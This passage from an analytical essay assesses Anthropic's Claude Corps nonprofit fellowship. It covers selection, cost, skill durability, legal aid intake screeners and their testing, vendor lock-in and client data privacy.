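Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. A salary of $95,000 is 27 percent more than $75,000, but Ellison put the advantage at 20 percent. According to the annual report, 62 percent of graduates found full-time technical jobs, yet the figures are 67 percent for students who completed one course, 71 percent for two and 76 percent for three. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate for every subgroup, so these figures must cover different groups of people.

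CodePath presents the rise from 67 to 76 percent as a sign that each additional course helps. The courses may help, but as with Ellison's pay comparison, the rise could instead reflect differences between the students. Those who finish three demanding courses on top of a degree are probably more persistent than those who finish one.

Even if CodePath's courses caused the whole difference, Claude Corps might not have the same effect, because CodePath's students were mostly earning computer science degrees and aiming for engineering jobs, while a fellow may have no degree and spend the year at a small charity. A closer precedent is the Futureforce Tech Launchpad, which CodePath runs with the software company Salesforce. Students spend ten weeks on site, and everyone in the 2025 group went on to a Salesforce internship. But Salesforce was training people for its own internships, and few hosts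 can offer fellows anything similar.

### Who gets the places

A critic could say that Claude Corps picks people who would have done well anyway. Applicants must already use AI, and Anthropic expects them to be able to research a topic with it, get help with code and judge when an answer needs checking. The relocation rule also favors single graduates over people with a child or a sick parent.

Claude Corps is also open to people without a degree, and Anthropic specifically encourages applications from those who learned their skills outside college. CodePath has experience reaching disadvantaged students, since 74 percent of its students are low-income, the first in their family to attend college or from underrepresented backgrounds. But neither partner has promised that the fellows will have similar backgrounds, and Claude Corps has no income limit.

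How much good the program does depends heavily on who gets in. A graduate who turns down a $75,000 software job to become a fellow gains $10,000 in pay that year. Someone who would otherwise have earned $30,000 in a warehouse gains $55,000, and the experience will probably change her later career more than the graduate's.

The program's two goals conflict when it selects fellows. A host wants the most capable fellow it can get, especially if nobody on its staff can rescue a failing project. To help the fellows most, Anthropic should favor capable people with few other good options, who are harder to identify in 65 minutes of interviews. The selection criteria reward drive and skill, so they lean toward what hosts need.

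Anthropic asks applicants for voluntary demographic information, partly for what it calls equity tracking. Publishing a summary for each cohort would help answer the criticism. Data on fellows' previous earnings and family income would be even more useful, because they would give some idea of what alternatives the fellows had.

### Scale and price

About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so Claude Corps has roughly one place for every 4,000 of them. It can make a real difference to the entry-level job market only if others copy it.

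The program's cost would make it difficult to copy. At $150,000 per fellow, places for just 1 percent of those four million people would cost $6 billion a year, or 40 times Anthropic's total commitment. Even without the $85,000 salary, the program costs $65,000 per fellow, more than twice the full cost of Year Up. CodePath spends $1,630 per enrollment on its ordinary courses, so $65,000 would pay for about 40 enrollments. A year of real work may well be better than a course, but it would have to be much better to justify the extra cost.

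That comparison leaves out the help that nonprofits get for the money, and a later version could be cheaper. If hosts or other employers paid most of the salary, as firms cover most of Year Up's cost, the same budget could support many more fellows. That would also test whether employers value the work enough to pay for it.

### How long the skills will last

Fellows spend a year working mainly with one company's AI, and the tools change every few months. Some of what they learn in 2026 could be out of date before they apply for their next job.

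Drawing on CodePath's earlier work, Ellison answers this worry by arguing that students who master programming become able to master whatever tools come next. That is plausible for someone who has spent years learning to code, but less convincing for a fellow who has never programmed and relies on Claude to write her software, because she may finish the year without understanding much of the code.

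The Year Up trial gives more reason for optimism. Its earnings gains barely shrank over the seven years of the study, even though information technology changed a good deal. This is probably because a good first job leads to a second, where people learn newer tools at their employer's expense. Fellows could benefit in the same way if employers take the fellowship seriously.

CodePath treats it as an open question which skills "hold durable value in the AI era", and the research arm it shares with Anthropic plans to study this. Prompting tricks will probably become outdated first, since newer models tend to need fewer of them. Finding out what a charity's staff need and testing whether a tool gives them good answers should stay useful for longer, because someone has to do both no matter which company makes the model.

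## The case that it gives nonprofits skills they cannot afford

The second argument for Claude Corps is that charities need people who can find out what their staff need, build a tool that helps and test whether it works, and many can't afford to hire them. This argument would hold even if every fellow could easily have found another job.

Social Finance argues that nonprofits face growing demand and tightening budgets, and that many lack the technical staff to bring AI into their work. The Hilton Foundation's *Listening to Nonprofit Leaders* (2026) summarizes a survey in which hundreds of nonprofit chief executives described rising demand and less certain funding. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Key Findings From Our Nonprofit Technology Survey*, most nonprofits spend less than 3 percent of their budgets on technology, while companies spend nearly 6 percent.

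The hosts describe the same problem. In Anthropic's launch post, the Reef Environmental Education Foundation says it hopes for tools that a small team could not otherwise build. MyFriendBen, a small team that works on public benefits, wants "not just a one-time fix, but lasting skills and workflows". Jennifer Blatz, who runs StriveTogether, told Gamboa that she hopes her two fellows will help standardize AI use across its 27-state network. She also called AI "a tool – not the whole strategy" and said that building trust would remain human work. All three organizations had just been promised free staff, so their statements are better evidence of what hosts want than of what they will get.

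### Is software enough?

Recent surveys suggest that most nonprofits already have AI software and that few have changed much because of it. This supports adding a fellow, who would be an expensive extra if a charity could get the same benefit from a subscription.

For its *2026 Nonprofit AI Adoption Report*, Virtuous, which sells fundraising software, surveyed 346 nonprofits in December 2025 about AI in fundraising. NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact* reports that 92 percent had adopted AI but only 7 percent saw a major impact. Among nonprofits with fewer than 50 staff, 41 percent saw a moderate impact, compared with 34 percent of larger ones, so being small doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

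A larger 2026 survey by the nonprofit technology network NTEN and the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan Group had similar results. It drew 917 responses, some from outside the US, and people could skip questions. *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70 percent of the 722 people who answered thought their organization was missing meaningful opportunities to use AI. Only 4 percent thought AI was meaningfully integrated into their work. In the US, 59 percent of 291 respondents said AI had helped with staff time or efficiency in the past year, but only 28 percent of 292 said it had helped their programs reach more people.

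People who answer surveys about AI are probably more interested in it than average, so the true rate of use may be below 92 percent. But that should make it more striking that so few see a major impact, since organizations keen on AI ought to benefit most from it.

A fellow can help with only some of the reasons for this. The most common barrier in the NTEN and Bridgespan survey was a lack of staff time to learn, which 34 percent named. A full-time fellow helps directly with that. A lack of clear policies, governance or strategy came second, at 29 percent. A fellow can draft a rule on whether caseworkers may paste client notes into Claude, but a senior manager has to adopt it and take responsibility for it. Cost came third, at 27 percent, and Claude Corps removes most of it for only a year.

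Some nonprofits also have doubts about AI that better training won't settle. Faunalytics' *Bridging The Gap Between AI Interest And Readiness*, based on a 2025 survey of 850 people in and around US and Canadian nonprofits, describes organizations that are under pressure to adopt AI but have concerns about privacy, bias and equity.

Software alone can do some good. Wong and colleagues describe Community Rebuilders, a Michigan housing nonprofit that gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to its team of about 60. The nonprofit reports saving more than 15 hours a week in campaign season, which it spends on calls to major donors and planning with program staff. That is useful, but it averages only about 15 minutes a week per employee.

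The best evidence that people need help as well as software comes from legal aid, which provides lawyers to people who can't pay for them. *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2025) describes a study in which 91 people got paid AI tools for up to two months. A randomly chosen subset also got "concierge" support, which included office hours, examples from peers and direct assistance. Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* reports that 88 percent of those with the extra support said AI had a positive impact, compared with 62 percent of the others.

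Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but the participants judged the results themselves, and those who had received personal help may have been more generous. AI models have also improved a lot since the study, so staff may need less help today.

Chien and Kim's result supports Claude Corps, but it also supports the much cheaper option of having one adviser hold office hours for many organizations. They proposed a national help desk for legal aid along those lines. To justify $150,000, a fellow has to do things that a help desk can't.

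Fellows can keep helping staff after a nonprofit adopts an AI tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarizes a randomized trial of an AI assistant for caseworkers handling public benefits such as Medicaid. The assistant improved their accuracy by 40 percent on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, however, caseworkers tended to use it less over time, and the evaluators concluded that adoption needs continued support from the organization. A fellow who works alongside the staff can notice when they stop using a tool and ask them why.

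A fellow can also build tools for the host's own work. Chien and Kim think that tools designed under the direction of legal aid lawyers could expand services far more than giving those lawyers a chatbot. Much of the case for a fellow therefore depends on whether she can build such a tool well.

### A legal aid intake screener

One of Anthropic's sample projects, a legal aid intake screener, is a good test of the argument because the need is obvious and mistakes can be serious.

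Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) reports that legal aid groups received nearly 2 million requests in 2022 and turned away about half for lack of resources. At the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, callers can wait an hour or more at busy times for a 20-to-30-minute interview. The staff member who answers has to apply more than 30 eligibility rules, which change with funding.

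*Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (LawSites, 2025) suggests that legal aid organizations are also fairly open to AI, though the survey behind it covered only 112 legal aid professionals and the legal software company Everlaw ran it with partners. For *Innovating for Access*, Behnke (2026) interviewed people in the field in fall 2025 and found that some organizations had built AI tools for intake while others didn't know where to start. The second group would probably gain more from a fellow.

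#### What she would build

A fellow could start from a design that already exists. Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, describe a screener for housing cases that they piloted with four legal aid programs in Missouri. It works in the following way:

1. The tenant opens the screener on her phone. Ordinary code checks the fixed requirements, such as whether she lives in the right area.
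2. She describes her problem in her own words, leaving out anything that identifies her.
3. The software sends her description to a language model together with the local program's written rules for accepting housing cases.
4. The model replies that she seems to qualify, that she clearly doesn't, or that it needs more information, in which case it can ask up to ten follow-up questions.
5. She sees the result, a warning that it could be wrong, and the phone number for a full intake with a person.

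The whole process takes about five minutes. Ordinary code suits the fixed requirements because it gives the same answer every time and a lawyer can check it. The model does what code does badly, such as deciding whether "I got kicked out" means an illegal lockout.

Sorting errors can do harm even in Anthropic's version, which sounds easier because it sorts callers by problem and doesn't decide who gets help. A tenant who misses the deadline to answer an eviction lawsuit often loses automatically and then faces a lockout. If the screener sends her to the benefits team and nobody opens her file for a week, she could lose her home. A caller with a question about a security deposit who lands in the wrong queue will mostly just be annoyed. If a fellow reports only that her screener is right 95 percent of the time, she leaves out which callers it sorts wrongly.

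#### How she would test it

Steenhuis and Westermann wrote 16 scenarios and decided how each of three programs should respond to them. They tested eight models on the resulting 48 cases, for 384 results. The best model scored 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong answers of a given type and missed ones. Together, the eight models produced 83 unnecessary follow-up questions, 49 wrong acceptances and only 3 wrong denials. It is better for a screener to err toward acceptance, because a wrong acceptance takes up some staff time, while a wrong denial can make a tenant lose her case.

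The best model's answers differed from the researchers' in 9 of 48 cases. In two of those, the researchers were wrong because they had overlooked a rule that applies in Kansas City.

These were 2024 models, and current ones are much better at applying written rules, so a fellow today should expect a higher score. But upgrading to a better model can still make a tool worse, so somebody has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. GPT-4-turbo scored highest in this study, ahead of newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers think this is because they had refined their instructions on GPT-4-turbo.

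Small tests can also miss serious problems. In early 2025, a team of Stanford students tested an intake chatbot in San Bernardino on 16 scenarios. Its eligibility decisions matched those of human experts about 90 percent of the time, and it never turned away an eligible client. The result is encouraging but weak evidence. A screener that wrongly rejects one eligible caller in twenty would have a 44 percent chance (0.95 to the 16th power) of making no wrong rejections in 16 tests, even if every test caller were eligible. A fellow would need 59 eligible test cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong rejection.

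She also has to check for the opposite problem, because a screener that marks everyone as urgent turns no one away but saves no time. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested AI on a similar task, deciding what kind of care a patient who calls a nurse line needs, using 566 invented cases. When asked directly, models recommended more care than necessary in up to 44 percent of cases. On a subset of the cases, that rate was up to 50 percent for those models and at most 2 percent for a system that made the model work through the written guidelines nurses use. The number of missed emergencies stayed low. A fellow could copy the guideline-based approach only if the clinic has written its rules down clearly. In Missouri, the best model scored 0.94 with one program's rules and 0.69 with another's.

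#### Who would check it

The clinic's own staff are best placed to find the errors. In *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report*, Hagan and Al Haider (2026) describe a later Stanford class in which one team built a telephone intake system. The students tested it with invented callers and then with volunteers. When the legal aid group's paralegals tried it, they found problems that the earlier tests had missed. The Spanish version had broken down, and the system misrouted some cases and rejected some callers too early. The team concluded that it should have brought in a real tester by the third week.

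The same team also stopped the system from rejecting anyone. It now marks a caller as possibly ineligible and leaves the decision to a person. This protects clients from the worst error, being wrongly turned away by the system, and removes one reason for callers to lie to it. But staff have to review every flagged case, so the clinic saves less time than it would with a fully automatic screener.

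Review after the call doesn't catch every kind of mistake. In San Bernardino, the chatbot's summary of one test case covered the eviction but didn't highlight mold in the apartment, which could have supported a separate claim. A paralegal who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about mold. Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way* describes a partial solution in Mid-Missouri, where applicants can correct the AI's reading of their problem. That should help with obvious errors, but few tenants know which details matter in court.

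### Can a beginner do this?

Hagan and Al Haider's class was close to a trial run of Claude Corps. Five student teams worked with three legal aid groups from January to June 2026. Most of the students had never built an AI tool, and most didn't know the area of law. They used Replit, a service that writes software from plain-language descriptions. Every team had a clickable prototype within weeks, but none of the tools was ready for wide release by the summer.

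The class supports Ellison's claim that beginners can now build what once took engineers, at least as far as the prototype. The teams built their prototypes quickly and spent most of their time on expert review, testing and fixing bugs. The teachers warn that turning a good demonstration into a tool an organization can rely on takes months or years.

Some of the errors were hard to see. One team built a chatbot that interviews disabled tenants and drafts a letter asking the landlord for a change to the home or its rules. After a long conversation, the model could produce a polished letter that left out something the tenant had said early on, such as a request to keep a support animal. The students fixed this by saving each key fact as the tenant gave it and writing the letter from those facts. A beginner who tested only short conversations would probably have missed the problem.

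Fellows have some advantages over these students. They work full-time for most of a year and have roughly 1,500 hours for projects, while the students had other classes. Fellows also sit in the same office as the people who will use the tool, and Anthropic promises them advice on software design and testing.

But the students had help that many fellows will lack. Their teachers spent the previous autumn finding partners and choosing suitable tasks. The teams mixed people from law, computer science and policy, whereas a fellow may be one of only one or two people at the host who build anything. The students were also at Stanford, and some were already studying computer science.

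Security is the clearest gap. The telephone team decided that a professional engineer would have to review its AI-written code before any real client used it. Wong and colleagues describe a similar practice at HSF, a larger organization that supports students and has a budget of about $70 million. HSF uses AI agents to write prototypes, and its software engineers check them and add security features. A small legal aid clinic has no such engineers. A screener that handles clients' immigration status or income needs a security review, but Anthropic doesn't promise one for each tool.

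The host's experts can also slow a project down. Several teams found that their pace depended on how quickly lawyers could review test cases, and a supervising attorney might review only one batch a month. At that rate, an 11-month placement would allow at most 11 rounds of corrections.

A beginner can therefore probably build a useful screener for staff to use under supervision, if she starts testing early and someone qualified reviews the code. Letting the public use it unsupervised in the first year would be unwise.

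Simpler projects, such as summarizing inspection reports for a housing organization, carry less risk and may suit more fellows.

### After the fellow leaves

CodePath's job ad promises fellows a portfolio project that is "still running six months after you leave". That is a sensible goal, because a tool may need to run for years to save as much as it cost. Suppose a clinic does 6,000 intake interviews a year and a screener saves ten minutes on each. That frees 1,000 staff hours a year, worth $35,000 at $35 an hour in pay and benefits. If the fellow spent half her year on the screener, it accounts for about $75,000 of the program's cost, and the clinic would have to use it for more than two years to save that much. If it broke after six months, it would recover less than a quarter of that cost.

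Maintenance then falls to the host, and Anthropic advises hosts to start planning for it early. Hagan and Al Haider's students scored lowest on maintenance and felt least prepared for it. Legal aid rules change often, so a screener with last month's rules will give confident wrong answers. In Missouri, the priorities for accepting cases can shift from week to week as grants start and end.

The students found a promising solution, which was to keep the legal rules in plain English, separate from the code, so that a paralegal could change a rule by rewriting a paragraph. In one design, the software then reruns a set of test cases before the change takes effect. The telephone team set up a folder where staff upload the new federal poverty guidelines each year. If a fellow builds her tools this way, the host's staff can maintain them after she leaves.

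Someone still has to maintain the AI tools, though. Lone Star Legal Aid, which has built its own, says this work includes gathering feedback, evaluating performance, getting experts to review answers and updating information. Nonprofits also have to pay for AI use once the program's credits run out. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Are Embracing AI but Many Struggle to Find Funding* reports that nearly half of the AI-powered nonprofits in one survey said adopting AI had raised their expenses.

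Hiring the fellow would solve much of the problem if the host could match her salary. Community Rebuilders has about 60 staff and a budget of about $5 million, or roughly $83,000 per employee to cover everything, including rent and services. An organization the size of HSF could find the money much more easily, so the hosts most able to keep their fellows are likely to be those that least needed a free one.

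Hiring a technical employee may make a nonprofit readier for AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Nonprofits Really Feel About A.I* describes a survey in which readiness seemed to depend on whether an organization had hired a technology or data specialist, not on its size. Organizations that hire specialists may already have been more interested in technology. But if the specialist is the cause, a host could lose much of its readiness when the fellow leaves, unless the colleagues she trained can take over.

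Sharing tools would make maintenance cheaper. Hagan and Al Haider say that legal aid organizations across the country keep rebuilding the same basic parts, and their lab has started a public collection of designs and tests, the Legal Help Commons, to prevent this. Claude Corps could easily repeat the problem by leaving several clinics with their own screeners, each understood only by a fellow who has left. If those clinics shared one design and kept only their local rules separate, a single engineer could maintain it for all of them.

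## The objection that it spreads Anthropic's product

Fellows will probably build nearly all of these tools with Claude, because Anthropic trains them on it, gives them credits to use it and accepts only its own customers as hosts.

A host must have the Team or Enterprise plan of Claude for Nonprofits, and Anthropic requires applicants to enter their Claude account ID number to confirm this. A charity that already pays for ChatGPT or Gemini can take part, but it has to buy Claude as well. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude for Nonprofits* lists the Team plan at $8 per user per month and Enterprise at $10. Lake (2026), in *Claude for Nonprofits gets new fundraising skills*, reports that the Team plan now has a minimum of two users. At that minimum, a nonprofit can qualify for $192 a year.

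Critics worry more about what happens later. The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* predicts that hosts will build their work around Claude and be left with AI systems tied to Anthropic when the fellows leave. Keosha Varela writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that many nonprofits have already been stuck with costly or unsuitable software, such as a donor database, because replacing it takes so much work and money.

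This is vendor lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because switching is too difficult or expensive, even when another would serve it better. Claude Corps could cause it without anyone intending to. Suppose a fellow has to choose a model for a new tool. She has spent three weeks learning Claude, her free credits work only with Claude, and Anthropic's staff will answer her technical questions. She will probably pick Claude without comparing it to anything else, which is a sensible choice for her. A year later the credits run out and she leaves, so the host has to start paying for the tool without the person who could most easily have moved it to a cheaper model.

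### Three separate claims

Critics tend to combine three claims that need different evidence. The claims are that Anthropic gains from the program, that hosts become dependent on Claude, and that hosts end up worse off. Extra sales or a better reputation would show that Anthropic gains. Evidence of dependence would be hosts that want to leave Claude but can't afford to, or that never look at alternatives because switching would be so much work. To show that hosts end up worse off, a critic would have to compare how they fared with how they would have fared without the program.

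None of the three implies the next. For example, a charity can depend on Claude as it does on its email provider and be happy with both.

A host would be worse off with a fellow than without one only if later fees, failed tools or leaked data outweighed the benefit of a year of free work, which seems unlikely for most hosts. It is more plausible that a host would have done better in a similar program that let fellows use any company's model, because Claude could be more expensive or less suited to its project. Few hosts will have had that option, though.

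### Does it make sense as a sales campaign?

Anthropic doesn't publish how many seats its hosts pay for. Lake reports that more than 25,000 nonprofits use Claude and that over 75 percent of them have fewer than ten seats. Hosts may be larger than average, so the estimates below cover a wide range. The price of $40 a month for premium seats, which allow heavier use, is less certain than the others because it comes from an April 2026 forum post, *Changes to Claude for Nonprofits*.

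| Assumption about the 400 hosts | Calculation | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 standard seats each | 4,000 seats × $8 × 12 months | $0.4 million |
| 50 Enterprise seats each | 20,000 seats × $10 × 12 months | $2.4 million |
| 100 premium seats each | 40,000 seats × $40 × 12 months | $19.2 million |

At ten seats per host, Anthropic would need about 390 years to take in revenue equal to the $150 million it has committed. With 50 Enterprise seats, it would need more than 60 years. Even the third case, which is very unlikely because many hosts don't have 100 employees, would take almost eight years. These estimates don't subtract what Anthropic pays for the computing that Claude uses.

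Anthropic also earns fees from tools that call Claude through its API. If hosts kept spending as much as the program gives fellows in credits, those fees would add at most $2.5 million a year. Adding 50 Enterprise seats per host would bring the total to $4.9 million a year, and Anthropic would still need about 30 years to recover the program's cost.

Some of that money isn't new. The International Rescue Committee was already using Claude to communicate with local partners and analyze field data, according to NonProfit PRO's *Claude for Nonprofits Launches With Sector Discounts, Data Connectors and Training*, which describes the discount's launch in December 2025. The Montgomery County Food Bank was also using Claude before its fellows arrived.

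So selling subscriptions to 400 charities can't be the main reason for the program. Sales to the rest of the nonprofit sector could matter more. If the example of Claude Corps persuaded another 25,000 nonprofits to subscribe, with an average of ten seats each, Anthropic would take in $24 million a year and reach $150 million in a little over six years. But the program's 1,000 beginners would have to double the number of nonprofit customers by themselves, which is a lot to expect.

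Reputation is a more plausible motive. The Next Web notes critically that the donation is less than 0.02 percent of Anthropic's valuation. The program would therefore pay for itself if it made investors value the company just 0.016 percent more highly, because the owners would gain $150 million. No one could detect an effect that small in a share price, so no one can rule out this motive with numbers.

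The timing gives the suspicion some support. Gamboa (2026) reported in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* that the company released new tools for nonprofits and announced an extension of Claude Corps on October 26, the day it publicly filed for its share sale. The June launch had also come soon after a filing. Together, the two coincidences make it more likely that Anthropic chose the dates with investors in mind, though either alone would mean little. Elizabeth Kelly, who heads its work on beneficial uses of AI, told Gamboa that the nonprofit work is "so core to who we are as a public benefit corporation". That could also be true, since a company can believe in a program and still time its announcements to suit investors.

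Anthropic could also gain if the 1,000 fellows carry their habit of using Claude into other jobs. Suppose one fellow in ten gets a later employer to buy 100 standard seats at $20 a month each, the ordinary price with annual billing in Anthropic's *Updates to Claude Team*. Those seats would bring in $2.4 million a year, about as much as 50 Enterprise seats at every host.

Anthropic also learns about a market it doesn't know well. It helps define each fellow's first project, and hosts fill in a survey every month. Varela asks whether the sector's data and inner workings might be worth more to AI companies than the gifts are to nonprofits. This seems doubtful for a typical host, since the program spends about $375,000 per host, including the fellows' pay. Anthropic also has a cheaper way to learn. It built its October tools with about 30 nonprofits, including the Montgomery County Food Bank,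 before any fellow had started at a host.

### What a host could take elsewhere

The food bank expects two fellows, who will work on its outdated inventory system and on scheduling volunteers. An inventory system is mostly a database and ordinary code. Claude may write the code, but if the finished system never sends anything to a model, the food bank could keep using it after cancelling its subscription. A legal aid intake screener, by contrast, stops working without a model. How dependent a host becomes is therefore partly a matter of how often its fellow builds AI into a tool that doesn't need it.

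If a tool does need a model, switching it from Claude to another one is usually easy. A programmer can do it in a few hours if the fellow has kept the code that contacts Claude in one place, but it could take weeks if that code is scattered across the program, especially for someone who has never seen it.

Anyone can copy a prompt, but instructions refined on one model may work less well on another, as probably happened with the Missouri screener. If a clinic switches models, its lawyers may have to check the answers again.

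Most of a host's data shouldn't be a problem, because client and donor records normally stay in its own databases. More of its working knowledge may end up in Claude. In its May 2026 webinar *Claude for Nonprofits*, Anthropic encouraged nonprofits to keep background on their grants in Projects, which are shared workspaces, and their best prompts in Skills, which are saved instructions. Staff can copy most of this out by hand. But Anthropic has no automatic way to transfer old conversations even between two Claude accounts, so moving to a competitor probably won't be easy.

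The tools released in October could add to this. They come as a plugin, a package of skills and links to other software. One skill records where an organization keeps its donor data, grant files and finances so that the other skills can find them. Digital Matters' *The Claude for Nonprofits Plugin* (2026) warns administrators that the skills now appear in staff accounts without anyone adding them. Staff could come to rely on the plugin before a manager has decided whether they should.

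Links to other systems, such as a donor database, are easier to replace. Claude connects to them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI and Google also support. A host that switched to another model would have to set up the permissions again but may not need new software.

Habits probably matter least for staff who only chat with Claude, since other chatbots work in much the same way. Habits matter more for the few colleagues the fellow has taught to build with it.

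These costs can keep a host from switching suppliers. As a rough example, suppose that moving a screener takes a freelancer 60 hours at $100 an hour and the clinic's own staff 40 hours at $35, for a total of $7,400. If the clinic pays $2,500 a year for Claude and another supplier would charge half as much, the switch would take about six years to pay for itself, so the clinic stays. It is locked in, although it is free to leave at any time. But the cost of moving also limits the harm, because the clinic would leave if staying with Claude were going to cost it far more than $7,400 extra.

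The price could rise. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the June 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms lets the company change prices and suspend access without liability. Anthropic tells nonprofits that the discount lasts as long as they stay eligible, but it could presumably end the program. A host with ten standard seats would then pay the ordinary price of $2,400 a year instead of $960. That would be unwelcome, but $2,400 is less than 3 percent of a fellow's salary.

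So far Anthropic has mostly changed the terms in nonprofits' favor. It has cut the minimum number of users from five to two, added Claude Code at no extra cost and given nonprofits the same models as other customers. But a company that wants to win a market has good reason to be generous early on, so these changes aren't strong evidence about what it will charge in 2030.

Losing access suddenly could be worse than paying more. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, the company restored access on July 1. A clinic whose screener depended on one of those models would have needed a replacement at once. That is a reason to have a second model ready, whichever company supplies the first.

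### How good are the replies?

Anthropic's best reply is that hosts own everything their fellows build, and its agreement with each host will put this in writing. Without that right, a host that wanted to switch models might have to start over. But even a host that owns the code needs someone to make the switch.

Anthropic also plans to open-source "some of the core technology and infrastructure" behind the program, and its launch post in November still included the plan. This could let a university or a state government run its own fellowship, perhaps with another company's models, which would weaken the charge that the whole effort exists to sell Claude. Open-sourcing would do little for a clinic that wants to move its screener off Claude. The plan also doesn't mention the curriculum, which another organization would need to train fellows the same way.

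A fellow could do more to prevent lock-in than either promise does. In her last month she could run her tool's test cases on a competitor's model and write down the scores, the price and what had to change. For a well-built tool this might take a day or two. The host would then know what switching from Claude would involve while someone who understood the code was still there. CodePath could make this part of every handover. Anthropic describes the fellows' projects as helping hosts use Claude, and its Q&A for hosts doesn't say whether a fellow may build with anything else. The company could state clearly that she may, at almost no expense.

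### Client data

The choice of an AI supplier matters most where a leak could get someone hurt, as it could at two of the first hosts, RAINN and the International Rescue Committee. A sexual violence survivor's messages to RAINN might include an address her abuser is trying to find. A refugee's file at the Rescue Committee might name relatives who still live under the government he fled.

The host decides what a fellow can see, as it would with any contractor, and its administrators choose which outside systems Claude can connect to. But every host promises in its application to give fellows the data they need, and Anthropic suggests that supervisors widen access as trust builds. At RAINN, a fellow could build most of a tool with invented messages and leave the final tests on real messages to staff who already handle them, which would be slower but probably worth it.

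When a tool sends a client's words to Claude, they leave the host's systems. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." The customer keeps its rights to what it sends and owns what Claude produces.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, an organization can switch on a setting that lets Anthropic train on its data, but an administrator is unlikely to do that by accident. The feedback buttons are a bigger risk. When someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation and may use it for training. An employee who clicks thumbs down because Claude summarized a survivor's message badly may think she has only rated an answer. Hosts with sensitive data should tell staff not to use those buttons.

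The fellow's own account could be another gap. Her $2,500 in credits can pay for a Max subscription, which the commercial terms don't cover because Anthropic classes it as a consumer product. If she pastes case notes there, the protections above may not apply. She should handle client data only through the host's Team or Enterprise account, or through the API. The customer requirement helps clients here, because it ensures that every host has an account with the stronger terms.

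Even if Anthropic never trains on a conversation, it may store it for a time, and a court can order a company to hand over data it holds. For an organization that works with immigrants, that may be a greater worry than training. Anthropic's Enterprise plan lets customers set their own rules on how long data is kept, but the company aims that plan at larger organizations, and a shelter with six employees would normally get the Team plan.

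Varela thinks nonprofits should have at least an equal say in how AI companies' tools read and store their data, and in whether the companies can train on it. A small shelter can't negotiate that alone, but the first 19 hosts might be able to together, since they include national organizations whose names are valuable to Anthropic.

### What other companies offer

Other AI companies are courting nonprofits too. Varela reports that OpenAI's foundation announced another $50 million in June for its People-First AI Fund, which supports nonprofits and other public service organizations that use AI. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the software company Salesforce run accelerators that offer funding, free expert advice and months of training.

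Varela doesn't say whether any of these programs requires nonprofits to use the giver's product, so they don't show whether Anthropic's requirement is unusual. A charity can spend a cash grant on any supplier unless the giver attaches conditions, but in Claude Corps only the $10,000 grant is cash, and it goes toward hosting costs. Nearly everything else the charity receives is either a fellow trained on Claude or Claude credits. An accelerator could also steer a charity toward the sponsor's software, but its advisers don't spend a year in the charity's office building things.

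A discount always applies to a particular product, and Anthropic's is generous. When Anthropic's discount began in December 2025, VICE reported that OpenAI offered nonprofits 20 percent off ChatGPT Business, making it $20 per user per month on an annual plan. At Anthropic's price of $8, ten people could use Claude for $1,440 less a year. A charity might reasonably choose Claude on price alone, with or without a fellow.

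Nonprofits may find neutral advice harder to get than a discount. Lake lists the consultancies Accenture, BCG, Bridgespan and Deloitte among Anthropic's partners for helping nonprofits adopt Claude. A nonprofit that asks one of them which AI to buy should know about this connection, though the firms may well recommend other products when those fit better.

### Better terms

Varela wants nonprofits to treat offers like Claude Corps as a starting point for negotiation. She suggests they ask for shares in the AI company or grants that build their own capacity, subsidies so that fellows can stay on as permanent staff, and payments to communities for AI education, displaced workers and harm from data centers.

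The staff subsidy would reduce lock-in the most, because the host would keep the person who knows how the tools work. Paying half of one fellow's salary for a second year at each of 400 hosts would cost Anthropic $17 million, or about 11 percent of its commitment. Many small charities still couldn't afford the other $42,500, and an employee paid partly by Anthropic might hesitate to recommend a competing product such as Gemini.

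Shares would have the same drawback. They could be worth a lot if Anthropic does well, and a charity could sell them to pay for anything it needs, but until then it would have a financial interest in the company it buys from. The community payments concern how AI's profits should be shared and have little to do with software.

Varela also advises nonprofits to decide before accepting a gift whether and how they could later switch. Anthropic could help by setting aside $7,500 for each host to spend on moving its tools to any supplier. The fund would cost $3 million, or 2 percent of the commitment, and most hosts would probably never use it. It would give Anthropic a much better answer to the charge of lock-in and help it learn how many hosts stay with Claude because they like it.

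## The objection that a company should not decide how AI's gains are shared

Better terms for hosts would not satisfy Bella DeVaan, because she objects to a company setting the terms at all. DeVaan, who has studied the donations of the ultra-rich, told Gamboa that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies will not willingly give up enough profit to support everyone AI affects.
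2. They should not regulate themselves or define their own duty to give.
3. The public therefore has to decide, through government.

She wants stricter regulation of AI companies and worries that AI will otherwise create a permanent underclass of workers. She also thinks governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving it to the companies.

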